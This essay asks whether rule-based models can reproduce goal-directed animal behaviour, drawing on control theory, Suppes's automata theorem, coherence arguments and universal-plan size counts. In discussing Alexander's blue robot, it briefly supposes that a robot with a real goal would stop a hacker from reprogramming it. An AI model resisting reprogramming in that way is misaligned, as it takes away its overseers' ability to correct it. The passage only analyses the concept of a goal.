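# Can rule-based models reproduce goal-directed animal behaviour, and what evidence would decide it?

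## The question and the kinds of model being compared

Animals often reach the same result by different means when circumstances change. A rat that finds its usual path to food blocked may take another one. Observers call such behaviour goal-directed, a term that describes what they see without implying a cause. Psychologists have argued for about a century over what produces it. Some think a large enough set of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do this" could produce any behaviour of this kind. Others think some of it depends on a goal that the animal holds and acts to reach.

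### A robot that shoots at blue

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander (2011) illustrated the disagreement with an imaginary robot that carries a camera and a laser on a turret. It is programmed only to move forward a set distance, sweep the camera across the scene, compute the average red, green and blue values of the image, and respond if the blue value passes a threshold. In that case it stops, fires the laser at where the blue appeared, and drives on.

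An observer would say the robot's goal is to rid the world of blue objects. That description is short and predicts the robot's behaviour well in ordinary surroundings. Alexander then has a grey projector cast a hologram of a blue object into the room. On every visit, the robot fires through the hologram and ignores the projector, although destroying the projector is the only way to remove the blue. When someone fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things register as blue, it doesn't resist the lens or correct for it, and it starts shooting yellow things. Alexander also adds a module with human-level intelligence and teaches it how holograms work, but the robot's behaviour doesn't change because the module's knowledge has no effect on when the laser fires.

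Alexander concludes that the robot is a "behavior-executor". Its makers had the goal, and the code contains only an instruction to find what looks blue and shoot it. One reader objected in the comments that this is like denying the robot a goal because it consists of atoms. The objection is fair against any argument that rests on the program alone, since a machine with a goal would also run on a program. But it does not apply to the hologram and lens cases, where the goal description and the program description predict different behaviour and the program description is right.

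### Four kinds of model

A condition-action rule is an instruction of the form "if this condition holds, do this". In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig (1995) give the example of a driver who brakes when the car in front brakes. The stimulus-response link of behaviourist psychology is one kind of condition-action rule. In *The Louse and the Mars Explorer*, Kowalski cautions that "If it is raining and you have an umbrella, you put it up" may describe a person's behaviour accurately without being a rule that the person uses. Anyone who proposes a rule-based model of an animal is making the stronger claim that something in the animal uses such rules to generate its behaviour.

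The table sets out four kinds of model in order of what each adds.

| Model | What goes in | What it stores | What comes out | A change that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule table | The present input | One action for each possible input | The listed action | Two situations look alike but need different actions |
| Rules with internal state | The present input | Rules, plus a memory or a level such as hunger | An action and an updated memory | A case that no rule covers, or a memory that is out of date |
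| Feedback controller | The sensed value of some variable | A reference value for that variable | An action that depends on the difference | A disturbance too strong or too fast, or an obstacle that calls for a detour |
| Planner | The present input | A model of what actions lead to, and what each result is worth now | The action with the best predicted result | A change that the model does not contain |

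Suppose a hungry rat is in a small maze where a short left-hand path and a long right-hand path run from a junction to the same food. The rat normally goes left. One day a barrier closes the left path beyond a bend, out of sight of the junction.

A rat that runs on a rule table gets stuck. The table may well contain a sensible response to a barrier, namely to turn round. But back at the junction the rat sees and smells what it saw and smelled a minute earlier, the table holds one action for that input, and the rat goes left again. It will shuttle between junction and barrier for as long as the inputs stay the same. If the rat could see the barrier from the junction, one more entry would solve the problem. (Russell and Norvig also discuss a far larger table, with an entry for every possible history of inputs. That one does take account of the past, and its trouble is size.)

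The rat needs only one stored fact to choose the other path. It records "left is blocked" when it meets the barrier, then follows the rule "at the junction, if left is blocked, go right". Kowalski draws the same contrast between an imaginary louse and an imaginary robot exploring Mars. The louse has three rules: move forward if the way is clear, turn right at an obstacle, and stop when tired. The robot has similar rules but also records the places it has visited, which keeps it from going round in circles. Kowalski counts the louse's tiredness as an input because he treats the body as outside the mind. Someone modelling a whole animal would more naturally count tiredness or hunger as internal state. Either choice works if the modeller applies it consistently.

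Rules with internal state fail when the world changes in a way their author did not foresee. If someone moves the food to a third place, the rat's turning rules take it to an empty box. Russell and Norvig give the example of an automated taxi whose rules for when to turn work for only one destination and must all be replaced for a new one. The stored record can also become outdated. If someone removes the barrier, the rat keeps taking the long way round unless another rule sends it back to check.

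A feedback controller works differently. It compares what it senses with a reference value and acts to shrink the difference, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, describes the loop with two equations, which in slightly simplified form are:

*q* = *O*(*r* − *p*)

*p* = *Fq* + *d*

Here *p* is the sensed value of the controlled variable, *r* the reference value, *q* the system's output and *d* the disturbance, meaning whatever outside influence would shift the variable if the system did nothing. *O* is how strongly the system responds to a given error, and *F* is how strongly its output affects the variable. Both equations hold at the same time, because the output depends on the input while the input depends on the output. Solving them together gives:

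*p* = (*OFr* + *d*) / (1 + *OF*)

When the product *OF* is large, *p* stays close to *r* whatever *d* is. Suppose *OF* is 99 and the reference value *r* is zero. A disturbance that would have moved the variable by 100 units then moves it by one, because the output cancels the other 99. The controller has no list of disturbances and doesn't need to sense what caused the error, whereas a rule table would need an entry for each disturbance that looked different.

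The equations leave out delay, which can make a machine miss its target. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) describes a machine that steers towards a moving light and overshoots. The overshoot produces a stronger correction the other way, and the swings grow until the machine misses the light. Marken therefore notes that a loop with a high gain must respond slowly to work at all.

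Suppose a controller steers the rat, with the straight-line distance to the food as the controlled variable and zero as its reference value. If the floor tilts and the rat slides off course, the loop brings it back without a rule about tilting floors. But to get round the barrier, the rat must first go back to the junction, which increases the distance. A loop that only reduces the distance will hold the rat against the barrier. Marken retells William James's 1890 parable, in which iron filings drawn to a magnet stop at a card placed in between, while Romeo gets over the wall to Juliet. Marken treats Romeo as a control system and the wall as a disturbance. Yet the equations above only produce more or less of one output, and they include no way to select climbing rather than pushing. Supporters of the control view reply that animals contain many loops in a hierarchy, in which higher loops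 set the reference values of lower ones. A rat built like that could take "be at the junction" as a temporary reference value. Supporters would then need to explain how the higher loop arrives at that value.

A planner uses a model to predict the results of possible actions, and chooses by what those results are worth to it at present. Russell and Norvig distinguish this from following condition-action rules because it involves considering the future, including the question "What will happen if I do such-and-such?" After meeting the barrier, the planning rat removes the left path from its model, finds that the right path still leads to food, and goes right because it is hungry. If it had just eaten its fill, the same model would give it no reason to set out. Prediction alone is not enough for planning. Rosenblueth and colleagues mention a cat that runs to where the mouse is about to be, which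 requires extrapolating the mouse's path but not necessarily comparing the results of several actions of its own.

Engineers have built planners that learn their own models. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presented Dyna, a system that learned a model of its world while acting in it and used that model to plan routes. Such systems are also called model-based. A model-free learner, by contrast, stores how much reward its actions have brought in the past and does not predict what they will lead to.

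A planner fails when its model is wrong. Before the rat has met the barrier, it will plan a route through it. *Worksheet 9* (2019), a university course exercise, reproduces the section "When the Model Is Wrong" from Sutton and Barto's textbook, which includes the case of a maze whose open route later closes. Correcting the model takes time, and a planner that cannot revise its model will keep planning the blocked route.

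The same weakness complicates the blue robot example. Wei Dai, commenting under Alexander's post, imagined replacing the robot with a simple planner that models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers grids without blue. It would fire at the hologram just as Alexander's robot does. So a failure of that kind is evidence only against a planner with a good model.

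Success is just as ambiguous, because the rat with one stored fact and the rat with a model both end up on the right-hand path. An observer who sees the detour can rule out the memoryless table and the single distance loop, but cannot choose between the other two. The boundaries between the kinds of model are also not sharp. Russell and Norvig's rule-following agent with internal state uses knowledge of its actions' effects to keep its picture of the world up to date. Kowalski shows rules whose conditions mention a goal held in memory, such as a rule that if the goal is to have an object, the agent deletes that goal, adds the goal of being near the object, and picks it up. Rules with enough internal state can therefore imitate a planner, but whether they can reproduce every behaviour is a separate question.

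### Three meanings of "goal"

Part of the disagreement over the blue robot arose because one commenter and Alexander used "goal" in different senses. The commenter argued from control theory that the robot does have a goal, because firing its laser reduces the difference between the number of blue objects (the controlled variable) and zero (the reference value). Alexander replied that the program contains no such variable. Alexander also argued that a robot with the real goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it, whereas this one would let anybody do so.

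In one sense, a goal is the result for which a designer built a system or for which evolution selected it. The robot's makers wanted certain blue things destroyed. Kowalski's Mars explorer reports life to mission control, which is the point of the mission to its designers but just another action to the explorer, like turning right. Russell and Norvig state that goals in this sense need not be represented inside the agent. Their example is a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If the ball disappears on the way, the beetle carries on and makes the movements of plugging the entrance without it.

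A goal can also be a reference value, which is inside the system and affects what it does but requires no forecast or wanting. On balance, Alexander has the stronger argument about the blue robot, which doesn't seem to have a reference value. Its threshold looks a little like one, and in a world of solid objects its shots do reduce the blue, but it fires and drives on whether or not the blue has gone. A thermostat, by contrast, keeps the heating on until the room is warm.

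In the third sense, a goal is an outcome that the agent represents and wants. A planner has such goals, as does an animal capable of goal-directed action in the strict sense, which depends on knowing what an action produces and on how much the animal currently wants that outcome. Alexander's hacker test requires more, because a rat could want food and know which path leads to it without doing anything to protect that want from change.

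Much of the dispute comes from switching between these senses, which even careful writers do. Marken describes the error in a control loop as the gap between what an organism "wants" and what it is getting, a choice of verb that treats a reference value as a desire. Rosenblueth and colleagues first call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, then ground the idea in voluntary human action, and finally restrict "teleological" behaviour to behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A target-seeking torpedo meets this last definition, but that does not show that it wants anything.

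### How the dispute developed

Edward Thorndike, working around 1900, proposed that reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response without becoming part of what the animal learns. Drummond and Niv (2024) contrast this theory with goal-directed control, under which a rat stops performing an action that no longer leads to the outcome. Clark Hull kept the stimulus-response link but did not limit the stimuli to those from the outside world. *Edward Tolman*, a set of teaching notes, says that Hull, Guthrie and Spence all allowed internal stimuli, such as those produced by a drive like hunger, to help explain behaviour. Tolman agreed that something must come between stimulus and response but saw no need to describe it in stimulus-response terms. He wrote of purpose in animals, and by 1948 he was comparing the rat's brain to a map room, in contrast to the rival school's telephone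 exchange.

Feedback entered the argument from engineering. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the 1943 paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict the position of enemy aircraft. The paper offered a way to describe purpose without claiming that a future event causes a present one, because the error that drives the action exists in the present. Rules also became more powerful. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, credit Emil Post with proposing production systems, which are collections of condition-action rules, as a general computational mechanism, also in 1943. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later used them to model human problem solving, with a memory that the rules could read and change. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, gives the production rule a role like that of the stimulus-response bond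 in earlier theories of learning. Simon, in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, calls productions "natural descendants" of those links, "though not identical with them". One important difference is that a production can respond to a goal in memory, which Thorndike's links could not do.

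## What it proves that a behaviour can be written as rules

Whether condition-action rules can reproduce every behaviour depends on what information their conditions can include. If the conditions can include everything that has happened to the animal so far, the rules provably can.

### A table for any behaviour

Suppose an animal acts over a fixed number of time steps. At each step it receives one of a finite number of possible inputs and then performs one of a finite number of actions. Suppose also that the same inputs in the same order always lead to the same action. The action at step *t* is then a function of the inputs up to that point:

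*a*ₜ = *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ)

There are only finitely many input histories of limited length, so anyone who knew *f* could list them all and write the correct action beside each. Each line of the list is a condition-action rule of the form "if the inputs so far have been these, do this", and together the lines reproduce the behaviour exactly.

Real animals' behaviour varies, so each line may need to hold probabilities instead of a single action. The history must then include the animal's own past actions as well as its inputs. For example, a rat might pick a side at random on its first visit to a maze and return to that side on every later visit. Its inputs at the junction are the same whichever side it picked, so only its earlier choice predicts the next one.

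The proof settles little because it assumes almost nothing. A table of this kind exists for the planning rat from the maze with the hidden barrier, and also for a thermostat that reads temperature in whole degrees. The table needs a line for every history the animal might have had, but a modeller who watches one animal for a thousand steps sees it use only a thousand lines. The proof shows that the other lines exist but not how to fill them in, and the number of lines soon becomes astronomical.

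### One stored bit

An animal must keep some record of its past to use a table of histories, which it doesn't need for a rule table. Suppose a rat repeatedly walks up the stem of a T-shaped maze, turning left on one trip and right on the next. The junction looks and smells the same each time. A rule table has one entry for that input, so a rat following it would turn the same way every time. Putting probabilities in the entry hardly helps. A rat that picked a side at random on each trip, with equal chances of left and right, would alternate perfectly through ten trips about once in 512 attempts, and any other fixed probability would make this even rarer.

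The rat needs to remember only one bit, not its whole history. At the junction, it turns left if the bit is 0 and right if the bit is 1, then flips the bit. Computer scientists call a device like this a finite automaton. It has a finite number of internal states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input.

The bit could also be stored outside the rat. Suppose the rat leaves a scent in whichever arm it enters and always turns away from the fresher scent. A rule table with two entries then produces the alternation, because the junction smells different from one trip to the next. Washing the floor between trips would stop the alternation. So whether a behaviour requires memory depends on what counts as part of the input, and the main theorem on the subject depends heavily on that choice.

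### Suppes's theorem

After Noam Chomsky's hostile 1959 review of B. F. Skinner's book on language, many linguists held that no stimulus-response theory could explain language learning, even in principle. Suppes (1969) responded in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata* by proving that for every connected finite automaton, there is a stimulus-response learner that, with unlimited training, comes to match it state for state. An automaton is connected if it can reach all its states from its starting state.

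Suppes's example is a rat in a maze with a black or a white card at each choice point. The experimenter rewards the rat for repeating its last turn when the card is black and for switching when it is white. If all the cards are white, the task is the same as the alternating rat's. The rat cannot learn the task by linking each card to one turn. The white card should lead to a right turn after a left turn and to a left turn after a right one, so each white-card trial undoes what the previous one taught. Suppes solved this by making the previous response part of the stimulus. "White card after a left turn" and "white card after a right turn" then count as different stimuli, and each has a single correct response.

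The rest of the proof shows that the learner eventually acquires all the links. An automaton with *p* states and *m* inputs has *mp* combinations of previous response and present input, and Suppes adds one more stimulus to start the automaton. That makes five links for the card maze. Each time an unlearned combination comes up, the learner has a fixed chance of linking it to the correct response. The experimenter reinforces only correct responses, so a link never changes once formed. Every input has some chance of appearing and every untrained response has some chance of occurring, so every combination can eventually come up. The probability that any link is still missing therefore falls towards zero.

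Suppes's colleagues disagreed about whether rats could learn the card task, though most were confident that pigeons could. Two of them, Diebold and Ebbesen, trained two pigeons to respond like a two-state automaton, with an error rate well under 1% over sequences of several hundred responses. But to reduce the load on memory, the procedure gave each bird an external cue to its own last response. With that cue, a rule table with four entries would be enough. The experiment shows that pigeons can learn the four combinations, but not that they can remember their last response without the cue.

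Suppes also applied the theorem to purpose. In 1960 George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had described plans as hierarchies of "TOTE" units, short for test-operate-test-exit. Each unit checks whether a condition holds, acts if it does not, checks again, and stops when it does. Miller and Chomsky later gave these hierarchies a mathematical form that a finite automaton can represent. Suppes concluded that stimulus-response theory could account for one well-defined sense of "intention, plan, and purpose".

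### What counts as a stimulus or a response

The automata theorist Michael Arbib thought the theorem was much less surprising than it looked. Once the previous response is part of the stimulus, the automaton's table is already a stimulus-response table, and the theorem follows from the assumption that a learner can acquire any such table. Suppes replied in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Automata and TOTE Hierarchies* (1969) that Arbib had assumed what needed to be proved. Suppes was right that it takes work to show that gradual conditioning reaches the table. But Arbib saw that the theorem gets its power from a definition that moves the automaton's memory into its input.

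Arbib also argued that an animal's input channels would be overloaded if they had to carry a full report of its progress through a plan. Suppes answered that nobody had shown this to be a problem, and that tasks often need fewer states than people expect. Adding two numbers column by column takes only two states, "carry" and "no carry". Arbib replied that the result about plans holds only for simple TOTE hierarchies that meet certain extra conditions, and mocked theorists who would avoid a few internal states by accepting a huge number of conditioning states. The two-card task has 64 of these by Suppes's count. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because the 64 are possible stages of learning: each of the five links is present or absent, and the last turn was left or right. A fully trained rat needs only the five links and a record of its last turn.

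Nelson (1975) raised a more damaging objection in *Behaviorism, finite automata, and stimulus response theory*. According to a review of the paper, Nelson had argued in 1969 that some automata cannot be described without mentioning internal states, which seemed to contradict Suppes. The 1975 paper resolved the conflict by distinguishing two kinds of automaton. Suppes's theorem concerns automata that start in a known state and whose states can serve as their outputs. Nelson considered automata that may start in any state and whose outputs are separate from their states, so the last response may not reveal the present state.

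Suppose a rat sits still while a series of clicks plays, then turns left if the number was even and right if it was odd. One bit of memory is enough for this task. But the rat visibly responds to every click in the same way, by sitting still, so adding its previous response to the stimulus does not distinguish even counts from odd ones. A stimulus-response theorist has to suppose that each click also produces some hidden response, which then acts as a stimulus for the next hidden response.

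Suppes (1975), in *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism*, accepted this, finding "no real issue between us", and presented a new theorem in which the learner makes a series of implicit responses before each visible one. The experimenter says only whether the final answer was right. The conclusion is weaker, since the trained learner now matches the automaton's performance but not necessarily its internal states. Suppes added that whether to call the hidden events responses or internal states was a matter of terminology. Suppes's *Current Directions in Mathematical Learning Theory* extends the approach to register machines, an idealised kind of computer that can carry out any computation.

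By that point "stimulus" covered traces of the animal's own past, and "response" covered events no observer could see. A theory with such broad terms can represent a planner as easily as a reflex, so evidence that an animal fits it is not evidence for the much narrower link that Thorndike proposed.

### Every behaviour also maximises something

A similar argument in the other direction comes from a debate about whether advanced AI systems would necessarily pursue goals. Some writers had argued that a rational agent must act as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each thing that might happen. Shah pointed out in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that this condition excludes nothing, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories.

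To construct one, take any behaviour *f* of the kind described above and consider complete histories of inputs and actions. Define the utility of a history *h* as follows:

*U*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one that *f* gives, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows *f* always scores 1, the maximum. If the behaviour is random, *U* can give 1 to every history it might produce. Shah's example was a robot that only twitches, which perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to histories with exactly those twitches. Alexander's blue-shooting robot likewise maximises a function that rewards firing through the hologram and driving on.

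The construction succeeds because the utility function may reward the actions themselves. "What the agent values" is as broad here as "stimulus" had to be for Suppes. The claim starts to rule out some behaviour when the utility function is restricted. Suppose utility depends only on how soon the rat eats, with sooner being better. A hungry rat does not maximise it by shuttling between the junction and a closed path while an open path leads to food. Grace (2021), who disputes Shah's conclusion about AI, uses a restricted sense of this kind in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, where a goal-directed system consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

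So every behaviour of this finite kind, including a planner's and a twitching robot's, can be described by both a table of rules and a utility function. Producing either description is not in itself a reason to prefer it as an explanation.

### Experiments on a closed box

Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any finite automaton and any finite experiment on it, another automaton would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in some other one. The experimenter can feed in inputs and record outputs but cannot look inside the machine. If an animal contains such a machine, no finite experiment of this kind could rule out every other machine.

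Suppose an observer watches the alternating rat make ten trips and records left, right, left, right and so on, ending with a right turn. The one-bit automaton fits this record. So does a machine with ten states, one for each trip, that stays in its tenth state and turns right on every later trip. The two machines first differ on the eleventh trip, when the one-bit automaton turns left and the ten-state machine turns right. If the observer watches a hundred trips, a machine with a hundred states can fit that record in the same way.

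If we know a limit on how many states the rat has, a finite number of trips can show that it will always alternate. Suppose the rat has at most nine states, always does the same thing in the same state, and has alternated for ten trips. It must have been in some state at least twice, and from the second time on it repeats whatever it did after the first. It made the same turn both times, so an even number of trips must separate them. The rat therefore keeps repeating an even number of alternating turns, and will alternate for ever. Ten trips are not enough to establish this for a rat with ten states, as the machine that gets stuck on the right shows.

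Moore obtained similar general results for machines that respond to varied inputs. If the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states, and the machine can get from any state to any other, some experiment of limited length identifies its behaviour completely, but the required length grows very quickly with the number of states. Animals also make errors and change as they learn, and nobody knows how many states a rat's brain has. A modeller can sometimes defend a limit for a particular task, such as how many past turns a rat can remember, and needs some limit of this sort to claim that the data support one rule model over its rivals.

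Even an unlimited experiment would identify only what the machine does. A rat that cycles through four states, producing left, right, left, right before it starts again, alternates for ever exactly as the one-bit rat does. Similarly, experiments on inputs and outputs could not distinguish a rule-based mechanism from a planning mechanism if both gave the same output to every possible series of inputs. Nelson also concluded that someone may know an automaton's full table and still be unable to predict its next action without knowing its complete history or having indirect evidence of its present state.

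### Goals that shape rules without being stored in them

A system that contains only rules can still owe its behaviour to a goal, as the programming language Gapps shows. Kaelbling's *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (1988) describes Gapps as a way of controlling robots that must react too quickly to plan every step. The programmer writes down a goal for the robot, along with rules for reducing goals to simpler ones. A compiler then translates these into a set of condition-action pairs. When the robot runs, a circuit tests the conditions and outputs the action paired with the first one that is true.

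The compiler works through the goal piece by piece. If achieving either of two goals is enough, it pools their condition-action rules. If the robot must pursue both at once, it combines each rule for one goal with each rule for the other, and keeps a combined rule only for situations where the two actions are compatible. A programmer can also rank goals, so that the robot drops the least important when it cannot satisfy them all.

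Kaelbling gives the example of a robot that can push blocks and talk. Its goals, in order of priority, are to avoid crashing, to get a block into a certain room, and to avoid bothering people. Normally it pushes the block. If the block is in a corner, getting into position to push would mean hitting a wall, so the robot asks a person to carry the block instead. An observer would see it reach the same result by different means when circumstances changed. Yet the compiler did all the reasoning about goals in advance, and the running robot only checks conditions.

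Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, call a fixed goal of this kind static. They regard it as only a specification and consider it "somewhat superfluous" to attribute it to the robot. It is a goal only in the sense that a designer built the robot to achieve it, much as evolution might shape an animal's rules so that it gets food.

Dynamic goals, by contrast, can change while the robot is running. Kaelbling's example is a robot with a standing instruction to follow orders, whose compiled rules respond to whatever command it has most recently perceived. To send the block-pushing robot's block to a different room, a programmer must compile a new set of rules. The order-following robot needs only a new order. Kaelbling and Rosenschein show that even this difference disappears if one looks only at the overall function from information to action. Suppose an agent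 chooses its action from its present goal *g* and its information *i*, using a function *f*′(*g*, *i*). The present goal must itself come from the agent's information and its fixed goals *g*₀. So the agent's behaviour is also a function of information alone:

*f*(*i*) = *f*′(extract(*i*, *g*₀), *i*)

Here "extract" is the step that computes the present goal. The machine on the right side of the equation uses this goal, but the left side has no term for it.

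The rules in a Gapps program can even depend on a planner. Kaelbling divides the robot into a perception part, which holds all the memory, and an action part. The perception part may plan a route to a room, while the action part has the rule "if a plan is known, carry out its first step". The robot then plans, even though its action part contains only condition-action rules. A modeller who found rules like these in the part of an animal's brain that controls movement would still need to find out what supplied their conditions.

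### What can separate the accounts

Predictions for untested cases are the most accessible evidence. A table of past observations has no entries for new situations, and a utility function constructed to fit past behaviour doesn't predict them either. To make a prediction, the modeller has to commit to a narrower hypothesis before seeing the result, such as a particular set of rules or a particular outcome that the animal values. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply to Shah, proposes a related standard. It accepts that the twitching robot maximises some utility function, but points out that a program that prints "twitch" predicts the robot equally well and is much shorter than one that models the whole world and its possible outcomes. On this view, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as pursuing a goal, an idea close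 to some formal measures of goal-directedness.

The reply also includes a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to an observer if treating it as goal-directed is the observer's best way of predicting it. Shah objected that many people without technical knowledge predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things. This is a good objection, because the looser version partly measures the observer's ignorance. It is weaker when two worked-out models are tested on the same new cases, because a poor model of a laptop will then lose to a better one.

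Limiting a model's memory and training also helps, because the existence proofs set no such limits. Suppes admitted in 1975 that a theorem about unlimited training is not a theory of how anyone learns. He proposed comparing the trial on which a model should make its last error with the trial on which real learners make theirs. If a rule model of the card task needed a hundred thousand trials and pigeons needed a few hundred, the model would be wrong about pigeons even though it eventually reached the right behaviour.

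Some rival accounts predict the same visible actions and the same practical limits, so only evidence about the mechanism can distinguish them. For example, the alternating rat might store a record of its last turn in a scent trail or in its brain. An experimenter could test the first possibility by washing the floor. If the rat still alternated, the experimenter could look for a brain signal that changed with each turn and try to reverse it between trips. A rat that relied on that signal would then repeat its last turn.

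## Counting the rules a finite system would have to store

A table of rules can reproduce any finite behaviour, but an animal would have to store the table in its brain. Robotics researchers argued in the late 1980s about how serious this limit is. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed that a robot in an unpredictable world should carry a universal plan, which specifies in advance an action the robot can take immediately in every possible situation. His example was a robot that stacks blocks while a baby wanders about and knocks them over. Whatever the baby does, the robot looks up the new situation and acts without further planning. In a 1989 article, *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg objected that the table would be far too large for any problem of interesting size.

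### Ginsberg's count

Suppose a robot has *n* sensors that each read 0 or 1, and *a* actuators that are each on or off. If every combination of readings can occur, there are 2ⁿ situations. In each of them the plan picks one of 2ᵃ combinations of actions, so the number of different universal plans is 2ᵃ multiplied by itself 2ⁿ times:

(2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ)

With two sensors and one actuator, there are four situations and 16 plans. With six sensors, there are 64 situations and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ plans.

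Ginsberg then counted the machines that could carry out these plans, taking each machine to be a circuit of logic gates with two inputs and one output per gate. Such gates come in 16 types, for the same reason that two sensors allow 16 plans. Someone who designs a circuit with *g* gates can choose their types in 16ᵍ ways. The designer must also wire up two inputs for each gate and one for each actuator, which makes 2*g* + *a* connections, and each connection can come from any of the *g* gates or *n* sensors. The number of circuits is therefore at most:

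16ᵍ(*g* + *n*)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ

For every plan to have a circuit, there must be at least as many circuits as plans. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns this condition into:

4*g* + (2*g* + *a*) log₂(*g* + *n*) ≥ *a*2ⁿ

The table gives the smallest *g* that satisfies the condition when the robot has a single actuator.

| Binary sensors | Situations | Gates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁴ |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
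| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 6.7 × 10²⁷ |

A rat's brain has roughly 200 million neurons, and its eyes alone have far more than 100 receptors.

Ginsberg gave the result as "on the order of" 2ⁿ gates. The exact figure for 20 sensors is about 34 times smaller, or 31,000 gates, but describing them takes about as many bits as the table of a million one-bit answers. Each gate needs about 34 bits, with 4 for its type and about 15 for the source of each of its two inputs. Settling for a rougher plan doesn't shorten the description either, because a robot with one actuator is already deciding only whether to act.

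The count applies to a typical plan, one picked at random from all possible plans. Circuits with 30,000 gates can carry out fewer than one in 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ of the plans for 20 sensors. In a typical plan, the action for one situation is unrelated to the action for a nearly identical one. A rat following such a plan might flee from a cat, then approach it because the cat had moved a whisker. Useful behaviour is much more regular. For example, the rule "run if any of these 100 sensors detects a cat" needs only 99 gates.

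Ginsberg saw that his argument might also rule out computers that plan, since a computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates. He replied that people do solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do", so a machine that copied their methods should manage it too. This reply weakens his argument more than he acknowledged. If a planner of moderate size can produce a behaviour, the behaviour has a short description and isn't typical of those counted, so the count doesn't show that rules for it would need much storage. An engineer could copy the planner into a circuit without memory by building a layer of gates for each step of its computation. The circuit would be large only if the planner took many steps before acting.

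### Impossible situations and rules with variables

Ginsberg's example of a hard problem was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can be stacked in 9!, or 362,880, different orders, and there are more arrangements if the blocks can stand in separate stacks.

Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, rejected the assumption that sensors vary independently. Suppose a robot has a sensor for every ordered pair of blocks that reports whether the first rests directly on the second. Nine blocks require 72 sensors, with 4.7 × 10²¹ combinations of readings. But a block cannot rest on two others at once or sit above itself, so almost all the combinations are impossible. Nine blocks can form only 4,596,553 arrangements, ignoring where the stacks stand on the table.

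Schoppers calculated that a plan for *w* possible states would on average need a size proportional to *w*/log *w*, which is still a long list when *w* is large. Actual universal plans for stacking *N* blocks were much smaller. Their size grew only as *N*³, while the number of states grew roughly as *N*ᴺ. Doubling the number of blocks therefore made the plan about eight times larger.

Schoppers traced the difference to variables in the rules. The rule "if some block *x* rests on a block you need, put *x* on the table" applies to any two blocks. Without variables, the robot would need a separate rule for each of the 72 pairs. An animal that can respond to "the thing in my way", whatever that thing is, could also manage with fewer rules.

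Plans also overlap. In *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson describe a universal plan as a large set of ordinary plans, one for each state from which the agent can reach the goal. Any two of these plans that pass through the same state share all their remaining steps. Bäckström and colleagues add that "compactness means structure", meaning that anyone who finds a short description of a behaviour has found a regularity in it.

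A designer can also shorten the rules by moving computation into the sensors. Nils Nilsson had built a universal plan for the fruitcake problem, but Ginsberg pointed out that it relied on special sensors. These sensors did most of the computation. One reported how much of the word was already in place, and another reported which block to move first to clear the top of a given block.

### Chapman's Blockhead

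Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, answered Ginsberg with a program that solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem. Chapman and Philip Agre had earlier written Pengi, a program that plays a video game without making plans. Chapman argued that Ginsberg's count would also prove vision impossible, since an arbitrary function of the pixels in an image would need an exponentially large circuit. Vision works because images have structure. The vision researcher John Tsotsos had shown that a little memory can also help, by reducing the circuitry needed from an exponential to a linear function of the number of pixels.

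A program called Blockhead copies whichever stack of labelled blocks is furthest to the right. Chapman showed it handling 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, ways, and reported that it acts correctly in all of them. Its central system is a circuit of 152 gates.

The circuit can be so small because it works through a few visual markers, which are pointers to places in the image, and never receives a description of the whole scene. The visual system signals whether a marker is over a block, the table or empty space, what label a marked block carries, and whether two markers are in the same place. The central circuit can move a marker a set distance, to the next object in some direction, to the position of another marker, or to something with given properties, such as a block labelled "e".

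Blockhead drops a marker on any block and moves it down to the table, then up one block. It makes the marker jump to the right until there is nothing left to jump to, which leaves it on the bottom block of the stack to be copied. If that block is an "e", Blockhead drops a second marker on another "e" and sends a third marker up from there to the top of the pile. If the second and third markers coincide, the second "e" is clear. If not, Blockhead puts the top block on the table and checks again. Once the "e" is clear, Blockhead moves it to the new stack, shifts the first marker up to the next letter, and repeats the routine until that marker is over empty space.

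Whether Blockhead is still a rule table depends on whether one considers only its central circuit or the whole program. The central circuit is close to a rule table, since it turns the latest output from the visual system into the next command. But the whole program can act differently on the same arrangement of blocks if its markers are in different places. By the definitions used here, Blockhead therefore consists of rules with internal state, and the marker positions are most of that state. It is not a planner because it never predicts the result of a move.

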